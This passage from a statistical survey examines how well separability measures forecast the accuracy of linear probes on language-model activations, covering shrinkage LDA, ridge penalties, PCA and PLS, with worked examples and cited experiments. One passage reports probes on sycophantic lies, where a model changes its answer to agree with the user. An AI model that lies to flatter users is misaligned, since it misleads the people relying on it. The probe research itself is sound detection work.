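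$$a=\min\!\left(\frac{1}{(n+1-2/d)\,\varphi},\,1\right),\qquad \varphi=\frac{\text{tr}(S^2)-(\text{tr}\,S)^2/d}{(\text{tr}\,S)^2+(1-2/d)\,\text{tr}(S^2)},$$

so nobody has to run the iteration. The number $\varphi$ measures how unequal the sample eigenvalues are. If the activations have heavy tails, their covariance is noisier than the Gaussian formula implies, and OAS will probably shrink too little.

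*Shrinkage MMSE estimators of covariances beyond the zero-mean and stationary variance assumptions* (2024) extends OAS to data whose mean is unknown. Class means are also unknown, but the correction should be small with hundreds of examples per class. *Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018) notes that the analytical formulas work nearly as well as the ideal $a$ only when their assumptions hold, and proposes leave-one-out cross-validation as a more flexible alternative. A version of the H-score for ranking pretrained models also uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

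Ledoit–Wolf and OAS both set the amount of shrinkage to minimize the expected squared error of the covariance estimate, not to improve classification. Directions with large variance dominate that error, while $\Delta$ often depends most on directions with small variance.

### Regularised discriminant analysis and the ridge penalty

Pulling out a factor of $1-a$ gives

$$S_a=(1-a)\,(S+\lambda I),\qquad \lambda=\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{\text{tr}\,S}{d}.$$

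The factor changes the length of the weight vector $S_a^{-1}\hat\delta$ but not its direction, where $\hat\delta$ is the difference of the sample means. Shrinkage LDA therefore uses the direction $(S+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat\delta$. Statisticians call this method regularised discriminant analysis and usually credit it to Jerome Friedman (1989). Friedman's full method also blends each class's own covariance with the pooled one, which allows curved boundaries.

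Ridge regression gives the same direction as shrinkage LDA. Suppose the two classes have equally many examples and are labeled +1 and −1. Fitting the labels by least squares with a penalty of $\lambda|w|^2$ on the weights gives a solution proportional to $(T+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat\delta$, where $T$ is the total covariance. When both covariances are computed by dividing by $n$, $T$ is $S$ plus a multiple of $\hat\delta\hat\delta^\top$, and adding this term changes the solution's length but not its direction.

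The match is approximate for logistic regression. A strong ridge penalty keeps the scores small, where the logistic loss is close to a quadratic. With a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}|w|^2$ added to the average loss, the probe's direction is then close to $(S+4\lambda I)^{-1}\hat\delta$. As the penalty grows, the direction approaches $\hat\delta$, as it does for shrinkage LDA when $a$ approaches 1. With a weak penalty the two methods can differ, because logistic regression weights examples near the boundary more heavily.

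### A shrunken distance read as an accuracy

Suppose two Gaussian classes have uncorrelated coordinates with within-class variances of 100, 25 and 1, and their means differ by (2, 2, 3). Then $\Delta^2$ = 4/100 + 4/25 + 9/1 = 9.2, and the best linear accuracy is 93.5%. Assume the means and covariance are known exactly, so shrinkage is the only source of error.

The average variance is 42. With $a$ = 0.1, the shrunken variances are 94.2, 26.7 and 5.1. The squared distance drops to 4/94.2 + 4/26.7 + 9/5.1 = 1.96, so the forecast accuracy, $\Phi(D_a/2)$, is 76%. But the classifier built from the same matrix has weights proportional to (0.021, 0.075, 0.588). The class means are 1.96 apart along these weights and the true standard deviation is 0.73, so the SNR is 2.68 and the classifier is 91% accurate.

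| $a$ | Forecast from $D_a$ | Actual accuracy of the shrunken classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 75% |
| 1 | 62% | 65% |

Nearly all of the signal is in the third coordinate, where shrinkage raises the variance from 1 to 5.1. The forecast includes this added variance as noise, although new examples don't contain it. The classifier is less affected because its accuracy depends only on the relative sizes of its weights, and the third coordinate still has by far the largest weight. In general, the true SNR is $D_a$ times the factor by which $S_a$ overstates the standard deviation along the classifier's direction. Here that factor is 1.92.

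The forecast can also be too high. If the means differed only in the first coordinate, shrinkage would lower the estimated variance there from 100 to 94.2 and make the classes look slightly further apart than they are.

As with the plug-in distance, the remedy is to measure the SNR on held-out examples, using $S_a$ only to choose the direction.

### What random-matrix theory adds

With real data, the errors in the sample means and sample covariance push the forecast up at the same time. In *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, Edgar Dobriban and Stefan Wager derive the accuracy of regularised discriminant analysis when $d$ and $n$ are both large and $g=d/n$ stays fixed. They assume balanced Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, and a mean difference with independent random coordinates of equal variance. Let $s_j$ be the eigenvalues of $S$, let $m$ (no longer the average variance)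 be the average of $1/(s_j+\lambda)$, and let $m'$ be the average of $1/(s_j+\lambda)^2$. Define

$$v=g\,m+\frac{1-g}{\lambda},\qquad v'=g\,m'+\frac{1-g}{\lambda^2},\qquad q=\frac{|\delta|^2}{4}.$$

The accuracy then tends to $\Phi(\Theta)$, with

$$\Theta=\frac{q\,\lambda\,m\,v}{\sqrt{q\,(v-\lambda v')/g+v'/v^2-1}}.$$

Everything in the formula except $|\delta|^2$ comes from the eigenvalues of the sample covariance. The formula becomes the one for ordinary LDA as $\lambda$ goes to zero, and the one for a mean-difference probe as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

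Here are the results for isotropic noise with as many examples as coordinates and $\Delta$ = 2, which makes the ideal accuracy 84%. The forecasts use the average squared shrunken distance.

| $a$ | Forecast from $D_a$ | Accuracy of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | above 99.9% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 74% |
| 1 | 92% | 76% |

The forecasts here are all too high, whereas in the three-coordinate example they were too low. More shrinkage also lowers the forecast even though it improves the classifier, so choosing $a$ to maximize the estimated separability would select the worst classifier in the table. Even at $a$ = 1, where the shrunken covariance is essentially exact, the forecast is 16 points too high because the errors in the sample means remain.

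Isotropic noise favours full shrinkage, but correlated noise usually doesn't. Dobriban and Wager study 500 examples with 500 coordinates, where correlation falls with the distance between coordinates. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.9 and the mean difference has length 2, the formula puts LDA without shrinkage at chance, the mean-difference probe at 62% accuracy, and a classifier with $a$ of about 0.08 at 98%, close to the ideal 99.9%. The Ledoit–Wolf criterion would give an $a$ of about 0.11, which is nearly as good. In their simulations at this size, measured error rates followed the formula closely.

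Another simulation used two covariance structures with similar condition numbers and the same ideal error of 1%. The trained classifier did far worse on one than on the other. Its performance depended on all the eigenvalues, so $\Delta$ and the condition number were not enough to predict it.

They call the ridge term "merely a heuristic" for classification, although it has a statistical justification in regression under their assumptions. The best penalty in ridge regression goes to zero as the signal gets stronger, but this doesn't hold in regularised discriminant analysis, where the best penalty increased with the signal in one of their correlated examples. $\lambda$ therefore has to be chosen by classification performance on validation data.

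The assumption most likely to fail in a language model is that the mean difference $\delta$ is random, which spreads the signal evenly over low-variance and high-variance directions. A formula that uses only the eigenvalues and the length of $\delta$ gives the same result for the 84% and 63% cases in the earlier two-coordinate example.

### When each layer gets its own $a$

When layers have equal widths and are measured on the same examples, the ordinary plug-in distance usually ranks them correctly. Shrinkage can make the ranking wrong because software usually estimates the shrinkage parameter $a$ separately at each layer, so the bias varies between layers.

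Suppose two layers have the variances 100, 25 and 1 from before, with mean differences of (2, 2, 3) at layer A and (2, 2, 2) at layer B. The ideal accuracies are 93.5% and 85%. With $a$ = 0.1 at both layers, the forecasts are 76% and 69%, which rank the layers correctly. If layer B gets $a$ = 0.01 instead, its forecast rises to 81%, above layer A's 76%. The two shrunken classifiers have accuracies of 91% and 85%, so layer A would still rank higher by accuracy.

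"Rogue" dimensions can cause a much larger error. For example, suppose two layers each have 1,001 coordinates and 250 examples per class. At the first, the noise is isotropic and $\Delta$ is 2. At the second, the classes are identical, and one coordinate has a variance of 10,000 while the rest have a variance of 1. The Ledoit–Wolf criterion sets $a$ to about 1 at the first layer, because the target is correct there. It sets $a$ to about 0.004 at the second, because any more shrinkage would distort the estimate of the one large variance. That leaves the other thousand coordinates almost unregularised, even though there are fewer examples than coordinates. The forecast is 96% for the first layer and above 99.99% for the second, but the trained classifiers would reach 72% and 50%.

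Standardising each coordinate before shrinking mostly fixes this example. The value of $a$ is then close to 1 at both layers, and the forecasts are 96% and 92%. The order is right, though 92% is still far too high for identical classes. *RAPTOR* standardises for a similar reason, so that a few high-variance coordinates don't determine the ridge penalty. Using the same $a$ at all layers removes one source of reordering, but layers with different spectra can still change order. For instance, at $a$ = 0.1 the forecast for layer A is 76%, while the forecast for a layer with isotropic noise and $\Delta$ = 2 stays at 84%.

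### A theory of ridge logistic probes

*RAPTOR* analyses penalised logistic regression directly. It models the activations of both classes together as a single isotropic Gaussian. An example $z$ standard deviations along a true direction gets the positive label with probability $\sigma(\kappa z)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the labels depend on $z$.

As $d$ and $n$ grow in fixed proportion, the trained weight vector settles down to a component of length $A$ along the true direction and one of length $B$ at right angles to it. Three equations determine $A$, $B$ and an auxiliary number from $n/d$, $\kappa$ and the ridge penalty. The accuracy is then

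$$E_z\!\left[\sigma(\kappa z)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{A z}{B}\right)+\sigma(-\kappa z)\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{A z}{B}\right)\right],$$

where $z$ is standard normal. For a given $\kappa$ it depends only on the ratio $A/B$. The same ratio determines how stable the direction is, because two probes trained on separate samples have a cosine similarity of roughly $A^2/(A^2+B^2)$.

A Fisher ratio can't simply replace $\kappa$ in this theory, because the two classes aren't Gaussian. When $\kappa$ is very large, the labels split the cloud of data points in half. The class means are 1.60 apart and the within-class standard deviation is 0.60, so $\Delta$ is 2.65. The Gaussian formula then gives an accuracy of 91%, but a probe with the right direction would make no errors. Labels made by thresholding a continuous rating, such as a toxicity score, probably resemble this model more than the two-cluster one.

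To test the theory on real activations, *RAPTOR* kept the model, dataset and layer fixed and varied the number of training examples in six steps. Across 12 settings, a predictor based on the accuracy formula had a median Spearman correlation of 0.86 with measured accuracy, ranging from 0.60 to 1. This is only weak evidence that the formula can forecast accuracy quantitatively. Accuracy normally rises with more data, so any predictor that also rises would correlate well. The reported correlation is the best over a grid of ridge penalties, and the predictor relies on scores from an auxiliary trained classifier. The test also doesn't compare layers.

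The paper's benchmark is better evidence that regularisation matters in practice. The training data were linearly separable at 152 of the 168 layers tested, so logistic regression without a penalty has no finite solution there. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, tuning the penalty on validation data raised accuracy at the selected layer by 3.1 points over a preset penalty and by 4.0 points over a mean-difference probe. On HateXplain, a collection of hateful and harmless posts, probes for Qwen2.5-32B had accuracies of 75.9% with the tuned penalty, 68.3% with the preset penalty and 70.2% with the mean difference. A badly chosen penalty can therefore make logistic regression less accurate than a probe that ignores the covariance, so anyone forecasting probe accuracy needs to know how the experimenter will set the penalty.

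### Hallucination probes in three models

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared a mean-difference direction, shrinkage LDA and ridge logistic regression on the same activations. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets of correct and hallucinated answers: TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), HaluEval-Dialogue (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848). The model read a pre-written answer, and the probe classified the activation at the answer's last token. They standardised the coordinates on training data, used five-fold cross-validation, and reported results for the best layer in each of the nine model and dataset combinations.

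| Method | Average AUROC | SNR it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the mean difference | 0.834 | 1.37 |
| Shrinkage LDA | 0.920 | 1.99 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 | 2.07 |
| Ridge logistic regression | 0.952 | 2.35 |
| Full whitening, then ridge logistic regression | 0.790 | 1.14 |

The values in the last column come from inverting the Gaussian AUROC formula. Shrinkage LDA closes 73% of the gap between the mean-difference projection and the ridge probe. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent complexity in the signal comes from how hard it is to estimate a covariance in about 4,000 dimensions, not from a curved boundary. A small neural network's AUROC was within 0.002 of the ridge probe's in every combination, which supports their conclusion about the boundary.

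They suggest that the remaining gap of 0.032 comes from non-Gaussian structure or an effect of the ridge penalty. Tuning may also contribute, because they used a penalty that had performed best in a sweep on all three datasets, while the Ledoit–Wolf method, which they cite for their shrinkage LDA, sets $a$ to fit the covariance.

Whitening multiplies the activations by the inverse square root of their covariance, which gives every direction the same variance. Because this map is invertible, it can't change the best possible linear accuracy, but it does change the effect of the probe's penalty. In ridge regression on fully whitened data, the penalty changes only the length of the weight vector, which points in the same direction as LDA without shrinkage. A logistic probe with a strong penalty behaves similarly. This probably explains the low AUROC of 0.790, and it fits the paper's explanation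 that whitening amplifies noise in low-variance directions.

The claim in the paper's title rests partly on another experiment, in which removing the mean-difference direction from the activations lowered AUROC to 0.499. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction is necessary. But removing it makes the class means coincide, so logistic regression is expected to perform at chance whatever the original geometry. The other directions can still help by cancelling noise, as the second coordinate does in the six-point example. Adding four of them to the mean difference raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.891.

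### Cohen's d as a forecast

Lee and colleagues also report Cohen's d along the mean difference, so the AUROC predicted by the Gaussian formula $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$ can be compared with the measured AUROC. They summarise d as 1.2 to 1.6, which implies an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87, the same as the measured range for that direction. The predicted and measured values agree less well when compared dataset by dataset.

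| Dataset | Cohen's d | AUROC from the formula | Measured along the mean difference | Ridge logistic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-Dialogue | 1.50–1.63 | 0.856–0.875 | 0.852–0.873 | 0.960–0.963 |
| FaithDial | 1.16–1.41 | 0.794–0.841 | 0.802–0.827 | 0.951–0.957 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.57–1.69 | 0.867–0.884 | 0.815–0.824 | 0.937–0.943 |

The formula is within 0.005 of the measured value for HaluEval-Dialogue in all three models, and within about 0.016 for FaithDial. It is 0.05 to 0.07 too high for TruthfulQA. As a result, d is highest on TruthfulQA in every model, although the ridge probe does worst there.

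Limited data may have inflated the estimate, because TruthfulQA is the smallest dataset. But FaithDial is only 1.4 times as large and shows no such error, so limited data probably isn't the whole explanation.

The shape of the classes explains little of the error either. Tests rejected normality for both classes in all nine combinations, with $p<10^{-4}$, but with thousands of examples such tests detect even small departures, so the size of the departure matters more. Skewness was at most 0.55 in absolute value, and excess kurtosis was between −1.1 and 0.2. A uniform distribution has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. Two uniform classes with a d of 1.68 would have an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for Gaussian classes, but the measured value for Llama on TruthfulQA was 0.815.

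All these forecasts are 0.05 to 0.16 below the ridge probe's AUROC because d describes only the mean-difference probe. Lee and colleagues also found that d was a worse guide to choosing layers than cross-validated probe scores.

They restrict their claims to ready-made answers, and a small pilot supports that restriction. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TruthfulQA, they took the mean-difference direction from ready-made answers and applied it to 817 answers the model wrote itself. AUROC fell to 0.477, and the directions for the two kinds of answer had a cosine similarity of −0.095. Separability measured on ready-made text therefore can't be assumed to predict how the same direction will perform on generated text, although a probe trained on the model's own answers might still work well.

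The direction also changes between datasets. Mean differences from different datasets had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.85 for two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different question categories. Mistral-7B probes trained on one dataset averaged an AUROC of only 0.70 on another, even after adaptation with 500 examples from the new dataset, while probes trained on the new dataset averaged 0.93.

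## Estimating separability after principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the covariance invertible by discarding dimensions, whereas shrinkage keeps every dimension and adjusts the variances. PCA finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of largest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the total covariance. Keeping the first $k$ of them reduces an activation of 4,096 numbers to $k$ numbers, called components. The experimenter then computes the class means, $S_W$ and any separability measure from these components.

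### What the projection gains

The experimenter fits PCA on training activations and applies the same projection to every later example. A linear probe on the retained components is still a linear probe on the original activations, but it has no weight along the discarded directions.

If $k$ is well below the number of examples, $S_W$ is invertible, and $k$ replaces $d$ in the formulas for plug-in inflation and for trained LDA. Suppose there are 250 examples per class in 400 dimensions, with $\Delta$ = 2. LDA trained on all 400 dimensions reaches 63% accuracy. If the first 50 components keep a $\Delta$ of only 1.5, the best possible accuracy falls from 84% to 77%, but trained LDA improves to 74%. The plug-in forecast falls from 99.9% to 80%, which is much closer to the truth. A well-penalised probe would gain less, because it would lose less accuracy in 400 dimensions.

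Face-recognition researchers adopted this method in the 1990s because each photograph had far more pixels than they had photographs. Peter Belhumeur, João Hespanha and David Kriegman (1997) called their version "Fisherfaces". They projected $N$ photographs of $C$ people onto $N-C$ components, the largest number for which $S_W$ can be invertible, and then applied Fisher's criterion. That may be good enough for recognising faces, but with so many components the plug-in distance has no finite average for Gaussian data, so forecasting accuracy requires a much smaller $k$.

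### When PCA discards the signal

PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, whether or not the classes differ along them. In the face photographs, the leading components mostly reflected lighting, and dropping the first three improved recognition. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) similarly found that the first component of embeddings from DINOv2, a widely used image model, was correlated with backgrounds and distractors.

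In the earlier example, with within-class variances of 100, 25 and 1 and a mean difference of (2, 2, 3), the first two principal components nearly coincide with the first two coordinates and hold 97.6% of the total variance. But the third coordinate contributes 9 of the 9.2 in $\Delta^2$. Keeping only the first two coordinates would cut the best accuracy from 93.5% to 59%. Keeping the first two components gives just under 60%, because they tilt slightly towards the third coordinate. Shrinkage with $a$ = 0.1 left the classifier at 91%, because it reduced the weight on the third coordinate without removing it.

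The trace ratio gives little warning. $J$ falls from 0.067 to 0.036, about half, while $\Delta^2$ falls from 9.2 to 0.23.

For two equally common classes, there is an exact formula for what $k$ components keep. Let $t_j$ be the total variance of component $j$ and $\delta_j$ the gap between the class means along it. The squared correlation between the component and the label is $\delta_j^2/(4t_j)$. Components are uncorrelated over the whole dataset, so these squared correlations add up to the share of the label's variance that the components explain:

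$$R_k^2=\sum_{j\le k}\frac{\delta_j^2}{4t_j},\qquad \Delta_k^2=\frac{4R_k^2}{1-R_k^2}.$$

In the example, $R^2$ is 0.055 with two components and 0.70 with all three.

PCA is therefore harmless, given enough data, exactly when the class means coincide along every discarded component. Even a small gap between them matters if the component's variance is small too. Suppose two coordinates have within-class variances of 100 and 0.25, and the class means differ by 10 and 1. The first component contains over 99% of the squared length of $\delta$, but dropping the second lowers the best linear AUROC from 0.94 to 0.76.

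In this example, the mean-difference probe's AUROC is 0.76 with or without the second component, because the first coordinate dominates its scores. A mean-difference probe is therefore a poor test of whether PCA has discarded anything useful.

In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish rhetorical questions from requests for information. Replacing the full activations with their first 64 principal components changed the AUROC of the mean-difference probe by less than one point. The 64th component explained well under 1% of the variance, so they inferred that later components would add little for logistic probes either. But a low-variance component can still correlate strongly with the label, and logistic regression can give it a large weight. Yao and colleagues would need to compare logistic probes with and without PCA to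 support the inference.

A difference-of-means probe and a trained probe can point in quite different directions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compares questions that Qwen3-1.7B refuses with questions that it answers wrongly. At the last layer, the difference of the class means lies almost entirely in the plane of the first two principal components, but the trained probe's direction is 63° away from that difference and partly outside the plane. The two components were still enough for 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always predicting the more common class, so in this case they contained much of the signal.

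### How many components a probe needs

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, tested how the number of principal components affects predictions of answer correctness. They used three 7-billion-parameter models from the Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families, with activations of up to 4,096 dimensions. At each layer, they fitted PCA on the training activations, then trained a ridge regression on the first $k$ components, with $k$ from 1 to 100. The regression predicted each multiple-choice option's correctness (1 or 0) minus the probability the model gave that option.

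The cross-validated $R^2$ rose gradually with the number of components $k$ and had not levelled off at $k = 100$ in any group of layers. In the first five layers, three components explained over 90% of the variance, so choosing $k$ by explained variance would have kept only those three and lost most of the signal the regression could use.

The signal was weak, with a maximum $R^2$ of 0.06 to 0.07 in the later layers. For a balanced two-class label, an $R^2$ of 0.07 would correspond to an accuracy of about 61% under the formula above. The curves also end at 100 components, so they can't show how many components would be enough.

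*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) did find a plateau. It gave language models sequences generated by a process with hidden states, and trained linear probes to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. Performance levelled off at roughly 64 to 128 components, and harder versions of the task needed more components. When $k$, the number of components kept, was small, the probes did worst in the middle layers, where the information was spread over many directions. A small fixed $k$ could therefore make the middle layers look worse than the early and late ones even if probes trained on the full activations did equally well at all of them.

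*State of Mind* (2026) found a similar number in a model of brain activity with a 2,048-dimensional internal state. On two of its tests, 12 components recovered half of the full probe's score, 48 recovered 80%, and about 100 recovered 90%. On one test, the leading 32 components scored 4.0%, compared with 1.5% for 32 random dimensions.

The safest approach is to repeat the measurement with several values of $k$ and check whether the ranking of the layers changes. The SNR on held-out examples shows where the signal levels off more reliably than the plug-in distance $D$ does, because the inflation of $D$ grows with $k$.

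### A fixed number or a fixed share of variance

Some experimenters choose $k$ to keep a set share of the variance, such as 98%. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found a case where this rule fails badly.

One way to measure how much multilingual models share representations between languages is to keep enough principal components for 98% of the variance, fit a Gaussian to each of ten languages, and count how often a token fits another language's Gaussian better than its own. This amounts to the error rate of a Gaussian classifier, so it measures class separability after PCA.

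At layer 14 of Qwen3-8B, the rule kept 2 of the 4,096 components, the minimum allowed, and the error rate was 90%, which is chance for ten languages. In OPT-6.7B, an older and mostly English model, the rule kept 3,477 components at the layer examined, and the error rate was at most 3%. From these numbers, one would conclude that a probe could tell languages apart in OPT but not in Qwen.

A logistic probe on the full activations identified the language with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model. In Qwen's middle layers, a probe on the kept principal components was at chance, while a probe on the discarded ones reached 96 to 99%. SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models showed the same pattern. In OPT and XGLM, the kept components worked about as well as the full activations. Lowering the threshold to 90% didn't help, since it still kept 2 components in Qwen3-8B and 2,144 in OPT-6.7B.

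Models also differ in how closely a direction's variance matches its importance to the model's own output. In GPT-2's final layer, one or two directions hold nearly all the variance. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) replaced that layer's activations with their projection onto 32 components, which should have preserved about 99% of the variance. GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 29 to 269. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen models, the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones the output depended on.

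Keeping a fixed share of variance also makes layers hard to compare, because the number of components $k$ can differ between layers. The plug-in estimate is then inflated by different amounts, as it is when layers differ in width, and a layer with no signal can rank above one with a $\Delta$ of 2.

$J$ has the opposite problem, because under isotropic noise it falls as more components are kept, even if $\Delta$ stays the same. If two layers both had a $\Delta$ of 2, $J$ would be 0.04 for a layer with 50 components and 0.005 for one with 400.

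Using the same $k$ at every layer removes both problems, although the share of the signal that PCA discards can still vary from layer to layer. A fixed $k$ is the better default for comparing layers, as long as their ranking stays the same when $k$ changes. Standardising each coordinate before PCA, as Kazei does, stops a few high-variance coordinates from dominating the leading components, but PCA can still discard a signal that lies in a low-variance combination of coordinates.

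### Mismatched probes and leaked test data

If an experimenter computes the measure on $k$ components but trains the probe on all dimensions, the forecast applies to a probe trained on only those components. With unlimited data, $\Delta_k$ can't exceed $\Delta$, so the forecast is a lower bound on the best full-dimensional accuracy. In the three-coordinate example, the forecast would be 60%, while the full probe could reach 93.5%.

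With limited data, the forecast can be too low because PCA discards signal, or too high because of sampling error. The full-dimensional probe may also fall well short of its best possible accuracy if the penalty is poorly chosen. These errors can cancel, so a forecast that matches the full probe's accuracy at one layer may not match it at the next. Training the probe on the same $k$ components gives a fairer test of the measure.

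Leakage occurs when test examples influence the forecast or the probe. Including them in the PCA is usually a mild form, because PCA doesn't use labels. If the labels were unrelated to the activations, a probe trained on these components would still average 50% on the test set. With a real signal, the probe may score somewhat higher on the test set than on new data, because the components were fitted partly to the test activations. Kazei avoids this by fitting the standardisation and the PCA on the training part of each cross-validation split.

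Using test labels to compute class means or $S_W$ is much worse, because the measure then fits noise in the examples on which it is supposed to predict probe performance. Choosing $k$ by test accuracy also leaks information about the test labels.

### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS) uses the labels to choose the components. *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025) describes the method as finding directions that maximise the covariance between the features and the label, whereas PCA maximises variance alone. With two equally common classes labelled +1 and −1, the covariance between the label and the projection $w\cdot h$ is $w\cdot\delta/2$. Among directions of unit length, this is largest along $\delta$, so the first PLS component is the mean-difference direction. PLS finds each later component by repeating the search after removing what the earlier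 ones explain.

In the three-coordinate example, with the means and covariance known exactly, the best accuracies are as follows.

| Components kept | PCA | PLS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 65% |
| 2 | 60% | 77% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 93.5% |

PLS keeps more of the signal here, but it is far more prone to overfitting. Suppose two identical classes have 250 examples each and isotropic noise in 4,096 dimensions. The sample means differ by chance, and the first PLS component points along that difference. Its SNR in the training data is about 5.7, which predicts 99.8% accuracy, although the true accuracy is 50%. Setting $d = 1$ in the bias formula would not correct this, because the formula assumes the component was chosen without the labels. A measure computed after PLS therefore needs held-out data even with a single component.

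*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared PLS with LDA for predicting whether a language model's answer is correct. Five PLS components gave an AUROC 7 to 22 points higher than LDA in every model tested. For GPT-2, the AUROC was 0.549 with LDA, 0.719 with one PLS component, 0.766 with five and 0.756 with eight.

The paper attributes LDA's weakness partly to the fact that it finds only one direction when there are two classes. But a linear probe on five PLS components also uses a single direction in the original space, so this can't explain the difference between linear probes. A more likely reason is that PLS doesn't invert a poorly estimated covariance matrix.

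Scaling also affects probe performance. A mean-difference probe on GPT-2's raw activations had an AUROC of only 0.469, because a few large dimensions dominated it. When each coordinate was standardised, mean-difference probes reached 0.72 to 0.91 across the models tested. The first PLS component is a mean difference too, so its AUROC of 0.719 on GPT-2 is probably due more to standardisation than to PLS.

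## Numerical forecasts that have been tested

Most papers that compare a separability measure with probe performance report a correlation, which doesn't show whether the measure can predict the actual value. A few compare a formula's predicted AUROC or error rate with the measured one. The predictions were often accurate, but the classifiers were either probes trained on other data or simple rules based on class means.

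### What a fair test requires

A fair test has no parameters fitted to the outcome. If an experimenter chooses a scale factor to fit the measured accuracies, the forecasts will be about right on average even if the formula is poor.

The experimenter also has to compute the measure and the outcome on separate examples, so that the same sampling noise can't raise both.

Each forecast should be compared directly with the measured value. On a plot of one against the other, the points should lie on the line where the two are equal. A high correlation or $R^2$ isn't enough, because either can be high even when every forecast is off by the same amount or factor.

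A test of a forecast is also more informative when the outcomes vary widely. If every task has an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99, predicting 0.98 for all of them is accurate to within 0.01 but doesn't show which tasks will score higher.

### Testing old probes on new data

Ying and colleagues, who proved the Gaussian AUROC formula, also ran the most thorough test of it. They trained a logistic probe on one dataset and applied it, unchanged, to another. They split the second dataset in half, computed the probe's SNR $s$ on one half, and measured its AUROC on the other. The forecast AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, which has no fitted parameters.

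The main tests used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B and 24 datasets. Ten datasets concerned truthfulness, six concerned gender (for example, classifying tweets by the writer's gender), and eight were general language tasks such as sentiment and news topics. Ying and colleagues repeated the truthfulness tests at layers 20, 50 and 65, and in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In all eight combinations of model, layer and subject, the measured values mostly lie close to the predicted curve.

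The agreement is more convincing because some probes transferred well and others failed completely. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) had already described this pattern for the truthfulness datasets. Probes trained on one kind of true and false statement usually worked on other kinds, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In another dataset, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counted as the lie. Probes trained on that dataset had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. This corresponds to an SNR of −0.82, so the formula also covers probes that tend to score false statements above true ones.

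Ying and colleagues show the agreement in plots but don't report an average error. Some scatter is unavoidable because the smallest dataset has 371 examples, and an AUROC of 0.75 measured on half of them has a standard error of about 0.035.

This forecast has little practical use, because computing $s$ requires labelled examples of the target task, and anyone who has those can measure the old probe's AUROC on them directly. The test is mainly evidence that probe scores in these models are close enough to Gaussian for the formula to work.

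### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

The paper's main subject is a related forecast based on comparing two probes. Let $w$ be the probe from the other dataset, $w^*$ a reference probe trained on the target dataset, and $T$ the total covariance of the target activations. The Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) is

$$\text{MCS}=\frac{w^\top T\,w^*}{\sqrt{w^\top T\,w}\,\sqrt{w^{*\top}T\,w^*}}.$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores over the target examples. Replacing $T$ with the identity matrix gives ordinary cosine similarity, which depends only on the weights.

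Ordinary cosine similarity and the MCS can take nearly opposite values. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with total variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The cosine similarity of the weights is −0.98. But the second coordinate hardly varies, so nearly all the variation in both probes' scores comes from the first, and the MCS is +0.98.

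To derive the relation to AUROC, suppose the target classes are equally common and the reference is Fisher's direction, $w^*=S_W^{-1}\delta$. Then $T=S_W+\frac14\delta\delta^\top$ and $S_W w^*=\delta$. Scale $w$ so that its scores have a within-class variance of 1, which makes $w\cdot\delta$ equal to $s$. The three products are

$$w^\top T w^*=s\left(1+\tfrac{\Delta^2}{4}\right),\quad w^\top T w=1+\tfrac{s^2}{4},\quad w^{*\top}T w^*=\Delta^2\left(1+\tfrac{\Delta^2}{4}\right),$$

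and dividing gives

$$\text{MCS}=\frac{s}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{1+\Delta^2/4}{1+s^2/4}}=\frac{s/\sqrt{4+s^2}}{\Delta/\sqrt{4+\Delta^2}}.$$

The numerator of the last fraction is the correlation between the old probe's scores and the labels (coded +1 and −1). The denominator is the same correlation for the reference probe. When $\Delta$ is large, the denominator is close to 1, so the MCS is close to $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$.

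Both this expression and $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$ are S-shaped functions of $s$ that flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. Its slope at the centre is $1/\sqrt\pi$, or about 0.564.

| SNR $s$ | MCS for large $\Delta$ | AUROC from the formula | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × MCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
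| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
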